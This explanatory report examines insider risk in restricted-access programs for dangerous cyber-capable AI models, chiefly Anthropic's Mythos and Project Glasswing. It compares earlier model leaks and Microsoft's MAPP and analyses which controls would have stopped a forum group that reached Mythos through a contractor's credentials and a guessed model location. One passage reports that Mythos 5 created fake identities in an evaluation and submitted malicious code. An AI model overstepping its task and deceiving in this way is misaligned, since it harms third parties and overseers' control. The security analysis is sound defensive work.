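# Insider risk at organizations given restricted access to dangerous AI models

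## How restricted access works and where insiders come in

Insider risk is the danger an organization takes on when it trusts people with things of value. Banks, spy agencies and laboratories that store dangerous germs have faced it for decades. Some AI developers now face a version of it because they share models they consider too dangerous for general release with selected outside organizations. This arrangement is called a restricted access program, and the outside organizations are called partner organizations. The developer vets each partner organization, but it has itself checked few of the employees and contractors who then use the model.

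Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs one such program. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of about 50 organizations that added roughly 150 more starting in June. The model's current successor is still open only to vetted organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Why a developer restricts a model and shares it anyway

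Mythos is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that can let an attacker in) and at writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Anthropic reported at launch, in *Claude Project Glasswing*, that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. A software company that learns of such a flaw can repair it, but a criminal who learns of it first can use it against everyone who runs the software. Both may send the model an identical request, so a filter that examines only the request cannot reliably tell them apart.

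Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can buy Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Vetted partners get the model with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic gives a similar reason for restricting the model's biology skills, which could help someone make a weapon, and it vets life scientists through a separate program.

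Withholding the model from everyone would be safer only if nobody else could build one like it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in a policy memo, *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, that OpenAI took only weeks to release a model with nearly the same scores on cybersecurity tests. They argue for giving defenders the stronger tools first, which they call "differential access", because attackers have direct financial motives and few obstacles to adopting AI, while hospitals and utilities often lack the staff and money to use it. Early results support part of this case. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But a flaw remains dangerous until somebody patches it,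 and Anthropic describes checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck.

The head start also creates a security risk. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that a model reserved for a few defenders becomes a valuable target, and that its security depends on the developer, the contractors who support deployment and every partner. The number of partners is likely to grow. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Each new defender adds to the benefit but also increases the number of people who could misuse the access.

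### One request, from keyboard to model

Suppose a bank is approved to test its own systems with Mythos and accesses the model through a cloud provider. A contractor supplies some of the bank's security staff. One of these workers tells a software agent, a program that uses the model to carry out multi-step tasks, to check whether a flaw in the bank's login server can be exploited.

| Link in the chain | What it can see | What it can control |
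|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests and answers, on routes where it receives them | Which organizations get in, what the filters block, when access ends |
| Cloud provider | The customer's account and, where it stores them, requests and answers | The customer's cloud account and the storage of its data |
| Partner (the bank) | Its own users and, with the right tools, their conversations | Who gets a seat, on which devices and for which work |
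| Contractor | Its worker's background and employment | Whom it hires, and how fast it tells the bank that someone has left |
| Employee | The task and the full answer | What to ask, where to copy the answer, who else uses the login |
| Software agent | Whatever its task and credentials open to it | Each step between the instruction and the result |

The worker's one instruction may turn into hundreds of requests, because the agent queries the model for the next step after each test result. For automated work, the customer can set up a service account, which Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* defines as "a named, non-human identity". Because this identity belongs to the program, the bank has to keep its own record of which worker started it. The agent may also overstep its task. Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) that Mythos 5 created fake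 identities during a British government evaluation and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

The bank decides who may give the agent its instructions. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organization applies once, and its administrator can then add people without a new application. This is organization-level trust, in which the developer vets the organization and leaves it to choose and supervise the users. Anthropic also applies some per-user controls, which are checks, limits or records tied to one identified person. Red Team Access, the tier for authorized attack testing, allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, allows up to 25. In both tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application. Defense Access, the broadest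 tier, has no default user limit for organizations, and on one type of subscription it covers every user, including those who don't do security work.

Anthropic's software enforces some safeguards by keeping a workspace, the compartment in which approved users reach the model, inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. Other safeguards rely on attestation, an organization's own statement that it meets a requirement, accepted without direct inspection. For instance, a Red Team applicant attests that it runs background checks and that its people work on devices it controls. A bank could attest to this in good faith even if its personnel office did the checks carelessly.

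A contractor's employee who uses the model at a bank answers to both companies. The bank sees the employee's work, but the contractor handles hiring and dismissal, and if it dismisses the employee on a Friday, the bank may not hear of it until Monday. When a company relies on an outside firm for all its testing, Anthropic wants the firm to apply in its own name and get separate approval for client work. Under the managed-service form of that approval, the client receives finished reports or patches and never prompts the model.

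What the developer sees depends on the access route. For its most capable models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default of storing requests and answers for at least 30 days, on the ground that some misuse shows up only across many requests. On Google's Agent Platform, customers in the verification program must switch on data sharing with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon stores requests made to the Fable models through Bedrock, its cloud service, for up to 30 days and may review them, but the developer does not receive them. The verification program requires human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic says Bedrock does not yet support, so for now the program admits Bedrock customers only if they hold an exemption from data retention. The exemption permits zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not keep requests and answers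 after processing them. The Bedrock customers with the most dangerous functions are therefore the ones whose requests may leave no stored content.

The bank's own security staff can sometimes see more than either company. Customers of Claude Enterprise, a business product, can feed the content of chats and uploaded files into their own monitoring tools (Anthropic, *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools*, 2026).

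### Four kinds of insider

An insider is a person who misuses authorized access, or whose access lets others do harm, whether or not the person intends it. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, center their definition on betrayal of trust and would extend it to AI systems by replacing "person" with "entity". They also sort insiders by how deliberate the act is, how far an outsider directs it, how well the insider hides it, when the insider turned, and how much access the insider has. These distinctions help separate four kinds of people who call for different defenses.

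A malicious insider misuses access deliberately, for private reasons such as money or a grudge. At the bank, this could be a tester who points the agent at a system the bank has no right to test, or who sells the exploit afterwards. Authorized testers write exploits as part of their job, so reviewing the content of their work may not reveal the misuse.

A coerced or bribed insider acts for somebody else. Martin and Mercer think insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, could do the most harm. Outsiders can also put pressure on the employer as a whole, which background checks on individual testers don't address. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes, as one of the grounds for rejecting an organization, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access.

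Careless insiders create risk without meaning to, for example by pasting a key into a public code repository or leaving an agent running over the weekend with access to everything. Other insiders lend access to friends, knowing that this breaks the rules but seeing no harm in it. Something like this happened with the first Mythos model on the day it was announced. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that a small group from a private online forum got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to the article, the group located the model with the help of details from a data breach at another company, and its members used Mythos regularly but avoided hacking tasks. A lender's motive matters less than it seems, because the lender can't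 control what the friends do with the access or whom they invite.

According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders became harmful after they joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common. A clean background check at hiring is therefore weak evidence about the same employee three years later, after a divorce, a debt or a missed promotion.

### Why a thief and an insider look alike in a log

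An outsider with stolen credentials is not an insider, because nobody authorized that person to do anything. The two can still look the same in an access log, which records which account used a system, when and for what, and may or may not include the content of the requests. If a thief logs in with a tester's password, the log shows the tester's name. With a shared credential, meaning a password, key or account that several people use, even a complete log does not show which of them acted.

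Other clues sometimes point to theft, such as a login from a strange country, an unknown laptop, or work at four in the morning. But an insider uses the expected laptop at the expected hours. The forum group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection, which would have made its requests look more mundane than those of the security professionals for whom Anthropic intended the model. Whether the group counts as outsiders or as an insider sharing access with others depends on what the contractor's worker knew and agreed to, which logs don't record.

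The defenses a partner should choose depend on whether it wants to stop stolen logins, lent logins or malicious testers. Phishing-resistant login typically relies on a physical security key or a trusted device that a fake website cannot imitate. It stops many thieves, and it makes lending awkward because the lender has to hand over the key or device or sit beside the borrower. It does nothing about malicious testers, who log in with their own valid credentials.

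### The arithmetic of scale

Let *p* be the probability that a given user commits or enables serious misuse within a year. The probability that this user does not is 1 − *p*. If the users are independent of one another, the probability that none of *N* users does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one case is what remains:

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*N***

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that gives about 39% for 5,000 users and 86% for 20,000. The value of *p* here is illustrative. It is not a measured rate, and the result depends heavily on it:

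| Yearly probability per user | 5,000 users | 20,000 users | 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These values of *N* are plausible. The earlier version of the verification rules moves Glasswing members into the tier with 25 seats. At 25 users each, 200 organizations would give 5,000 people access, even though the cap looks strict from inside any one company. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) that the security executive David Lindner estimated that thousands of people already had access when the first Mythos model had gone to only about 40 companies. Lindner thought a leak was nearly inevitable for that reason.

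Users also differ in risk. As long as each person's probability is small, the overall risk depends on the sum of these probabilities, so the average works well enough as *p*. A hundred people with a 1-in-100 risk add as much to that sum as 10,000 people with a 1-in-10,000 risk, which is a good reason to try to identify the hundred.

Independence is the weaker assumption. If all 5,000 users depended on the same contractor to manage their accounts, misuse might happen only when that contractor failed. With a 1 in 100 chance of failure per year, and 1 account in 100 misused after a failure, each user's yearly risk would still be 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of cases would still be half a case per year. But the chance of at least one case in a year would drop from 39% to about 1%, and a failure would lead to misuse of about 50 accounts, spread over many partners. The formula would therefore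 overstate how often misuse occurs and would not show how many accounts are involved when it does.

Real programs have both shared risks and risks specific to each user. Adding a shared weakness with a 5% yearly chance of failure to the users' own 39% raises the total only to about 42%, but the added failures could affect every partner at once. A flaw in a common login system could have this effect, as could a foreign campaign to recruit security staff across an industry. Shared risk is inherent in software agents because every partner runs the same model, so an input that misleads the agent at one bank may well mislead it at another.

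### What a control can change

Nobody can tell a person's *p* by looking at them, and rare insiders are hard to detect even with years of records. Organizations can more easily act on four other things: how many people have access, what each of them can do, how soon someone notices misuse, and how much harm happens before access ends.

Seat limits cap the number of people with access. Anthropic counts every administrator as a seat in the two capped tiers of its developer console, and an organization that exceeds its limit loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. That gives administrators a reason to remove people who no longer need the model. Background checks also keep the number down by excluding some of the riskier candidates. But cutting *N* from 20,000 to 5,000 in the example above still leaves a 39% chance of trouble, and removing defenders leaves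 fewer people to fix flaws.

The rule of least privilege gives each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that limits access in this way. The user picks a body of code that the organization owns. Mythos scans it in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. The user cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can steer the model directly. This seems right, and the design covers careless insiders and those who lend out their logins well, because a borrowed login to a scanner is much less useful than a borrowed login to the model. But a list of unrepaired flaws in a bank's code is still worth stealing, and some work,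 such as testing whether an attack succeeds, needs the direct access that the scanner withholds.

How soon misuse is noticed depends on what the log records and whether somebody reads it. If the log omits the content of prompts and responses, a reviewer can spot use at an unusual hour or a sudden jump in volume, but can't tell an exploit for the bank's own server from one for a competitor's. Under zero data retention, the developer's automatic filters still check each request as it arrives, but they may miss a pattern spread over several weeks, and nobody at the developer can go back and review the requests.

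The harm done before access ends depends partly on how long a credential lasts. A key that expires after seven days gives a thief a week at most. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a stricter approach that replaces permanent keys with short-lived credentials of limited scope. Insiders keep receiving new credentials, so stopping them depends on revoking their access. That requires someone to have noticed the problem and to know which account to close. The forum group got in on the day of the announcement in early April and, according to the reporting that Quiroz-Gutierrez summarized on April 23, still had access when the story was published. Revocation can end access to a model that runs on servers the developer controls, but it cannot take back an exploit the user has already saved or disable a copied model file.

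## Restricted AI models that leaked through partners, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, at least four restricted AI models reached people whom their developers had not approved. Two leaked as files that anyone could copy. The other two stayed on servers, and outsiders reached them through somebody else's access. The three earlier models were far less capable than Mythos, but their developers placed the same kind of trust in an approved group.

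### Three leaks before Mythos

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It offered the models' weights for noncommercial use to researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. Anyone with a strong enough computer can run a language model if they have a copy of its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Meta reviewed applications case by case, and the people it approved downloaded the weights to their own machines.

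About a week after the announcement, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent, a download in which everyone who fetches a file also shares pieces of it with others. Somebody else suggested that Meta add the link to its code page to save bandwidth. The uploader's identity and motive remain unknown. The most likely source is an approved researcher, or someone who got the files from one. The leak was public, so Meta didn't need to investigate to discover it. The company told reporters that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and it defended its way of releasing the model.

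Meta sent takedown notices to websites that offered copies, but these did not remove the copies on private computers. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop. From then on, Meta could not know who was using the model or for what. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed the risks before releasing LLaMA. A month later, Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, so it had little reason to keep trying to remove copies of the original.

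In January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Users soon noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only as an online service. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. He said the leaked file was a compressed copy of an older model and carried a watermark, a mark added so that a developer can recognize its own work.

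If Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently, the watermark would have identified the customer whose copy leaked, though Mensch did not say whether it worked that way. A watermark can help establish who is responsible for a leak, but it can't undo the leak. Mensch suggested on the download page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, and did not demand the file's removal. A developer that vets a customer for early access can find out whether it is a real business with a real use for the model, but has no obvious way to tell which of the customer's employees will be excited enough to share the model publicly.

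In 2024, OpenAI invited hundreds of artists to try Sora, its text-to-video model, before release, but kept the model's weights on its own servers. That November, a group of the artists put up a public page on Hugging Face that let visitors use Sora through the artists' credentials. In an open letter, the group complained that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid testers and as publicity, and that testers could share videos only with OpenAI's approval.

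Visitors made videos for about three hours before OpenAI suspended the test for everyone. This stopped the leak but also shut out hundreds of testers, most of whom had no part in the protest. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that testers had no obligation to give feedback. It released Sora to paying customers about two weeks later. The leak was easy to detect because the artists wanted OpenAI to notice it. Testers who wanted to keep the access for themselves would have told fewer people, and the leak might have lasted for months.

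### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on April 7, 2026. The launch partners were mostly large technology companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also included JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model through Anthropic's interface or any of three cloud providers. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them and others, which gave them good reason to use the model heavily from the start.

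Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June. It said that a successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Many were vendors that maintain code that other organizations rely on.

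This criterion measures what a partner protects and gives little indication of how well the partner supervises its staff. Partners that meet it may even supervise their staff less well, because a company whose software reaches 100 million people usually has many employees, suppliers and temporary workers. Members also brought in third parties to sort through the flaws that the model reported. These third parties may never have used the model, but they would have seen some of its most sensitive output.

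Each new organization also had to meet security requirements before it got access. In August, Anthropic called them "strict security control requirements" for protectors of critically important infrastructure. Neither announcement lists them, so an outsider can't tell whether members in the spring of 2026 had to give every user a separate login, or what rules applied to contractors. The terms Anthropic later published for its verification program are more specific and include seat limits and an attestation about background checks.

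Access widened further in late June, when the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its wider program for vetting security professionals, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members are moving to the program's Specialized Access tier, which has the fewest blocks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic and the US government will jointly review each applicant for that tier.

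Individuals can now join the program without the backing of an organization. Anthropic lists independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards, among the groups that may apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models with more of the safeguards left on. Organizations still vouch for their own people. When Mythos became available on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for US government work, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) invited account owners and administrators to apply on behalf of their security teams.

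There is no reliable count of individual users. Anthropic's announcements give the number of organizations, and the figure of "thousands" that circulated in April was one security executive's estimate. A count would also not show how much one user can do. At Booz Allen, a consulting firm in the early program, one analyst reviewed eight live systems across 138 code repositories in twelve days. The firm said a larger team would otherwise have needed several months. Someone misusing an account could presumably examine as much code as quickly.

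### The contractor incident

News of the forum group's access to Mythos Preview broke on April 21, two weeks after the launch. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

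Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* gives the source's account of how forum members gained access to Mythos. They look for information about unreleased AI models, partly with bots that search public websites for details developers have left exposed. One person had permission to use Anthropic's models because of contract work evaluating them. The group used that permission and guessed where Mythos was located online from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. That pattern had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a company that helps several leading developers train their models.

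The wording of the extract suggests that the source and the contractor's worker are the same person. If so, this was fully an insider case, because the worker knowingly took part in the group's use of Mythos and nobody had stolen the worker's login. Most of the detail would also come from a participant with a strong motive to describe the group as harmless. The screenshots and the demonstration are good evidence that the group had access, but much weaker evidence of what it did over the two weeks when no reporter was watching.

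Anthropic confirmed much less than the source alleged:

| Point | Anthropic's statement | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it happened | Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorized access | It did, from the day of the announcement |
| Route | The report concerned one of Anthropic's outside vendor environments | A worker's permission, combined with a guess about the model's location |
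| Extent | No evidence of access beyond the vendor environment or of effects on Anthropic's own systems | The group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models |
| Use | Not addressed | Harmless tasks such as building simple websites, with no cybersecurity requests |

The two accounts of the extent of the access can both be true. If the contractor's environment offered a set of unreleased models for evaluation, the group could have used all of them without leaving it. Techopedia cites unnamed people who said the activity took place on an outside development platform, not on the systems that serve Anthropic's ordinary customers. That would be consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't explain how a model that Anthropic had just declared too dangerous for general release became accessible from that platform.

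The Next Web calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance. How much blame each company bears depends on a detail that neither has made public. If Anthropic's servers accepted the contractor's credentials for any model, the gap was Anthropic's and the contractor could not have closed it. If Anthropic had shared Mythos with the contractor for a few named evaluators, and the contractor's platform opened it to its other workers, the contractor failed to enforce a limit that Anthropic had set.

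On either reading, the insider worked in Anthropic's own supply chain, among the people who test its models, rather than at one of the organizations that Anthropic had selected to defend critical software. Anthropic's vetting of Apple or JPMorganChase, however careful, did not cover this route. Details that leaked in the breach of one supplier, Mercor, apparently helped someone who worked for another. Any developer that uses Mercor may have had similar details exposed, and a shared weakness like this makes leaks at different companies less independent than they look.

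There seems to be no public account of the investigation's outcome. Anthropic's announcements about expanding access in June and August do not mention the incident, and it is unclear whether the worker lost access, whether the contractor kept its contract, or what Anthropic changed. The company had reasons to say little, since at the time of the report it was suing the US Department of Defense, which had labeled it a supply chain risk. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's case rested partly on the claim that it rigorously controls access to its most capable models.

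### Leaked weights and leaked access

The four leaks differ most in what the developer could do once it knew:

| Model | Who let it out | Motive | How the developer found out | Whether it could end the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Unknown, probably an approved researcher or someone close to one | Unknown | Public posts | No |
| Miqu, 2024 | An employee of an early-access customer | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral's chief executive | A public upload | No |
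| Sora, 2024 | Artists in the testing program | Protest | A public page and an open letter | Yes, within about three hours and for all testers |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's worker, according to Bloomberg's source | Curiosity about new models | Apparently from Bloomberg | Yes, though Anthropic has not said publicly that it did |

Someone who copies a model's weights can keep the model permanently. The developer has no log of how the copy is used, and the person who has it can train it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The main obstacle is hardware. A hobbyist could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop, but the largest current models need expensive specialized machines. That cost rules out most hobbyists, but not governments or well-funded criminals, whom a developer of dangerous models should worry about most.

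Someone who borrows access to a hosted model still uses it on the developer's or cloud provider's machines. Each request passes through any filters running there and may leave a record. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so heavy use by strangers could stand out on the bill. The developer can refuse further requests at any time, but can't take back the answers already given.

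Glasswing's members got only hosted access to Mythos, so none of their employees could have posted the model on 4chan, as someone did with LLaMA. This is probably the arrangement's most valuable protection, and it works no matter how careless a partner is, but it doesn't cover the people who run the servers. An AWS director pointed out that US citizens operate GovCloud's infrastructure, which narrows the pool of such people by nationality but doesn't show how closely anyone watches them.

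Hosting a model also lets a government stop its use after release. In 2026, according to Anthropic, the US government used its export control powers to order a halt to the use of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer could comply with that order by cutting off its customers' access. The same order about LLaMA in April 2023 would have had to be addressed to everyone with a copy.

The ability to revoke access does little good until the developer learns of a leak. Sora's testers announced themselves, while the Mythos group kept quiet for two weeks and then, as far as outsiders can tell, was discovered because it talked to a reporter. In none of the four cases is there public evidence that the developer's own monitoring caught the leak first. These cases may be unrepresentative, since a developer that catches a leak early has no reason to publicize it. The Mythos case is still discouraging,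 because Anthropic had withheld the model precisely to keep strangers from misusing it.

### Which controls would have stopped the group

Before passing a request to a model, a server should authenticate the user, by checking who they are, and authorize the request, by checking whether that user may have what they asked for. According to the source, the contractor's worker had real permission to evaluate Anthropic's models, and so would have passed authentication with legitimate credentials. The gap must then have been in authorization. Shane Fry, a security executive quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, understood the reported step to be as simple as asking for a different model.

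Limiting each worker to a list of assigned models, and refusing all other requests by default, would have stopped the group even after it guessed the model's location. It would also have blocked access to the other unreleased models. Keeping the location secret was not an adequate substitute, because the developer named its models by a pattern, and people at several companies knew the pattern and could work out the next name from each release. Access lists are inexpensive and long established, and IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) similarly describes the group's methods as ordinary and well known.

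The list would have failed if the worker's job had been to evaluate Mythos itself. Somebody has to test a dangerous model before its release, and a tester with a valid assignment can let friends watch, pass their questions to the model or lend out a login. The developer needs other controls for testers. An assignment that ended with the test would at least have limited the group's access to days.

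Named accounts would probably not have prevented the access, since the worker was entitled to one, but they would have helped once the story broke. The group gave a live demonstration, so a reporter could have noted the time of at least one session, and a log tying sessions to people would have narrowed the search to a few names. Anthropic could then have closed a single account. With a shared credential, it might have had to suspend the whole contractor, much as OpenAI suspended all its Sora testers. Named accounts may also deter workers from sharing access, because they would expect every session to carry their name. The source feared reprisal, which suggests that being identified mattered.

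Whether alerts on unusual use would have caught the group depends on what they were set to flag. An alert for hacking requests would have missed the group's simple websites, which an evaluator might also naturally ask a coding model to build. An alert for heavy use might have flagged the Booz Allen analyst with 138 repositories long before it flagged a few hobbyists.

The more promising signal is a mismatch between the user and the model. If nobody in a contractor's environment is assigned to test Mythos, any request for Mythos from there is suspicious, whatever it contains. But a system that can detect this mismatch can also refuse the request, so the alarm mainly serves as a backup for mistakes in the list of assignments. Failed attempts could provide an earlier warning. VKTR reports that the group tried several strategies before it succeeded, and some of the failures may have left traces.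 Those traces would have been hard to spot, because about 50 organizations were getting access to a new model at the same time, and their first logins and setup errors would have looked much the same.

Whether prompt revocation would have helped depends on whether the worker still had the job, and the accounts differ on this. The Next Web describes a person currently employed at a contractor. Bloomberg's text, as Slashdot quotes it, refers to a company for which the person "performed contract work", which could mean the job had already ended. If it had, someone should have closed the account then, and a credential that expired within hours would have ended access automatically once renewals stopped. If the person still worked there, the system would have kept issuing new credentials.

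It is also hard to tell whether stronger logins would have helped, because nobody has said publicly how the other forum members reached the model. A physical security key would not have stopped them if they joined a video call and told the worker what to type. A background check seems unlikely to have helped either way, because curiosity about unreleased models doesn't appear in a criminal record and would count in favor of someone applying for a model evaluation job.

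### Whether a leak was inevitable

David Lindner, the executive who gave the estimate of thousands of users, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" and that each organization Anthropic added made it more likely. That is hard to dispute as a claim about large groups, but the April incident is a poor example of it. Lindner was thinking of the roughly 40 companies in the program, and the reported insider was not working for any of them in its role as a member. The leak came through Anthropic's model evaluators, so it could have happened even if Glasswing had been limited to five members. A missing check apparently let the group in, and a developer can add a check without shrinking its program.

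Lindner also concluded that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. The reasoning is that a state has every means the forum had and many more, including money and threats. This is plausible even if the forum's method isn't available to everyone, because a state could recruit its own evaluator. Lindner offered no evidence of a Chinese breach, but the lack of public evidence doesn't rule one out, since a competent spy would leave no public trace. Lindner was also unsure how much of the model's reputed danger was marketing. If much of it was, a Chinese breach would be less alarming.

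Compared with the LLaMA leak, which nobody could undo, the incident can be seen as a tolerable failure of a restricted access program. Nobody reported an attack, Anthropic found no sign that the access had spread, and the model stayed on machines where Anthropic could cut off the group's access. These are advantages of hosting the model, and they would have held even if the contractor's security had been worse.

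The claim that the group used the model harmlessly offers limited reassurance, because the group had access for about two weeks before the news broke. According to The Next Web, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found complete, working exploits in the morning. A forum member could have tried the same thing on about fourteen nights. The group's restraint was voluntary, and the article notes that good intentions are not a reliable safeguard. Anthropic could check the claim if it stored the group's requests, but it has not said whether it did. It published its rule on keeping such records for its most capable models only later.

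Data on actual attacks are slightly reassuring. Todd reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined 300 vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic or Glasswing members and found in September that attackers had exploited two of them. If outsiders had been secretly running Mythos against the same software on a large scale, one might expect them to have found and exploited more of these flaws. But Garrity could count only flaws that defenders had also found, so his count would exclude any different flaw that an attacker found through borrowed access and kept secret.

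## Exploits and vulnerability details leaked from trusted security companies

Security companies are natural partners for a developer with a model like Mythos, because finding flaws and testing exploits is already their job. But comparable secrets have leaked from such companies before. Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its products before publishing the fixes, and at least one of those companies has leaked what it learned. A manager at another company, which develops exploits for the US government and its allies, sold its exploits to a Russian broker over three years.

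### How Microsoft shares flaws before it patches them

Microsoft releases most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers then compare the patched software with the old version to find the flaw it fixes, and attack customers who haven't installed the patch. *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* (Burt, 2012) reports that Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) because this kind of analysis was becoming more common. Members get details of the flaws early so that their antivirus and network products can block attacks by the time the patch comes out.

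In 2012, members received a technical description of each flaw, step-by-step instructions for triggering it, advice on detecting an attack, and proof-of-concept files. A proof of concept shows that a flaw is real, for instance by crashing the software. Microsoft's files were not malicious, but each contained the exact condition that triggers the flaw, which gives an attacker a good start on a working exploit.

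The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) put the membership at around 100 companies, at least 19 of them Chinese. Microsoft now sorts members into four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | New members, and any member that must by law report flaws to others |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Members with no such legal duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on threats |
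| Validate | Up to two weeks, according to The Wire China | A few invited members that test Microsoft's guidance |

To join, a company must sell security products that protect Microsoft's customers and must not make tools for attacking networks. It must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, show that it can protect the data, and declare any duty to report flaws to third parties. It then sends Microsoft comments on the data ten days after each monthly release, and a second report after 30 days on the protections it built and what they detected.

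This trust is placed in the organization as a whole. The conditions concern the company's business and products, and as Microsoft describes them, neither report has to list the employees who opened the data. A member that gives a proof of concept to three engineers could have the same standing as one that puts it on a drive open to the whole office.

### The leak that Microsoft proved

On March 13, 2012, Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature. Two days later, it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash unpatched machines. In *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012), a Microsoft director acknowledged that the code appeared to match what MAPP members had received.

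SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* describes the evidence that pointed to the program. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognized his own code in the public file. He had given the code to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's maker. The Initiative denied leaking it. The file also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, so it had evidently passed through Microsoft. In May, Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) that it had expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its nondisclosure agreement.

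The leak appeared to do limited harm, because the patch was already out and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take over a computer. Microsoft did not say who at DPTech had leaked the file or why, and SecurityWeek could not reach DPTech. One engineer may have posted it, or the company may have passed it on deliberately. Expulsion made sense in either case, because Microsoft's contract was with DPTech.

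### Two larger attacks and an unproven link

In early 2021, hackers broke into tens of thousands of organizations through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Investigates Whether Leaked ‘Proof of Concept’ Attack Code Contributed to Exchange*, which summarizes findings from the Wall Street Journal, reports that the first attacks began in January, weeks before Microsoft shared proof-of-concept attack code with some of its security partners. A leak of that code therefore cannot explain the first attacks. A second wave began around February 28, only days after Microsoft shared the code, and used tools that resembled it. Microsoft released its patch on March 2, a week earlier than planned.

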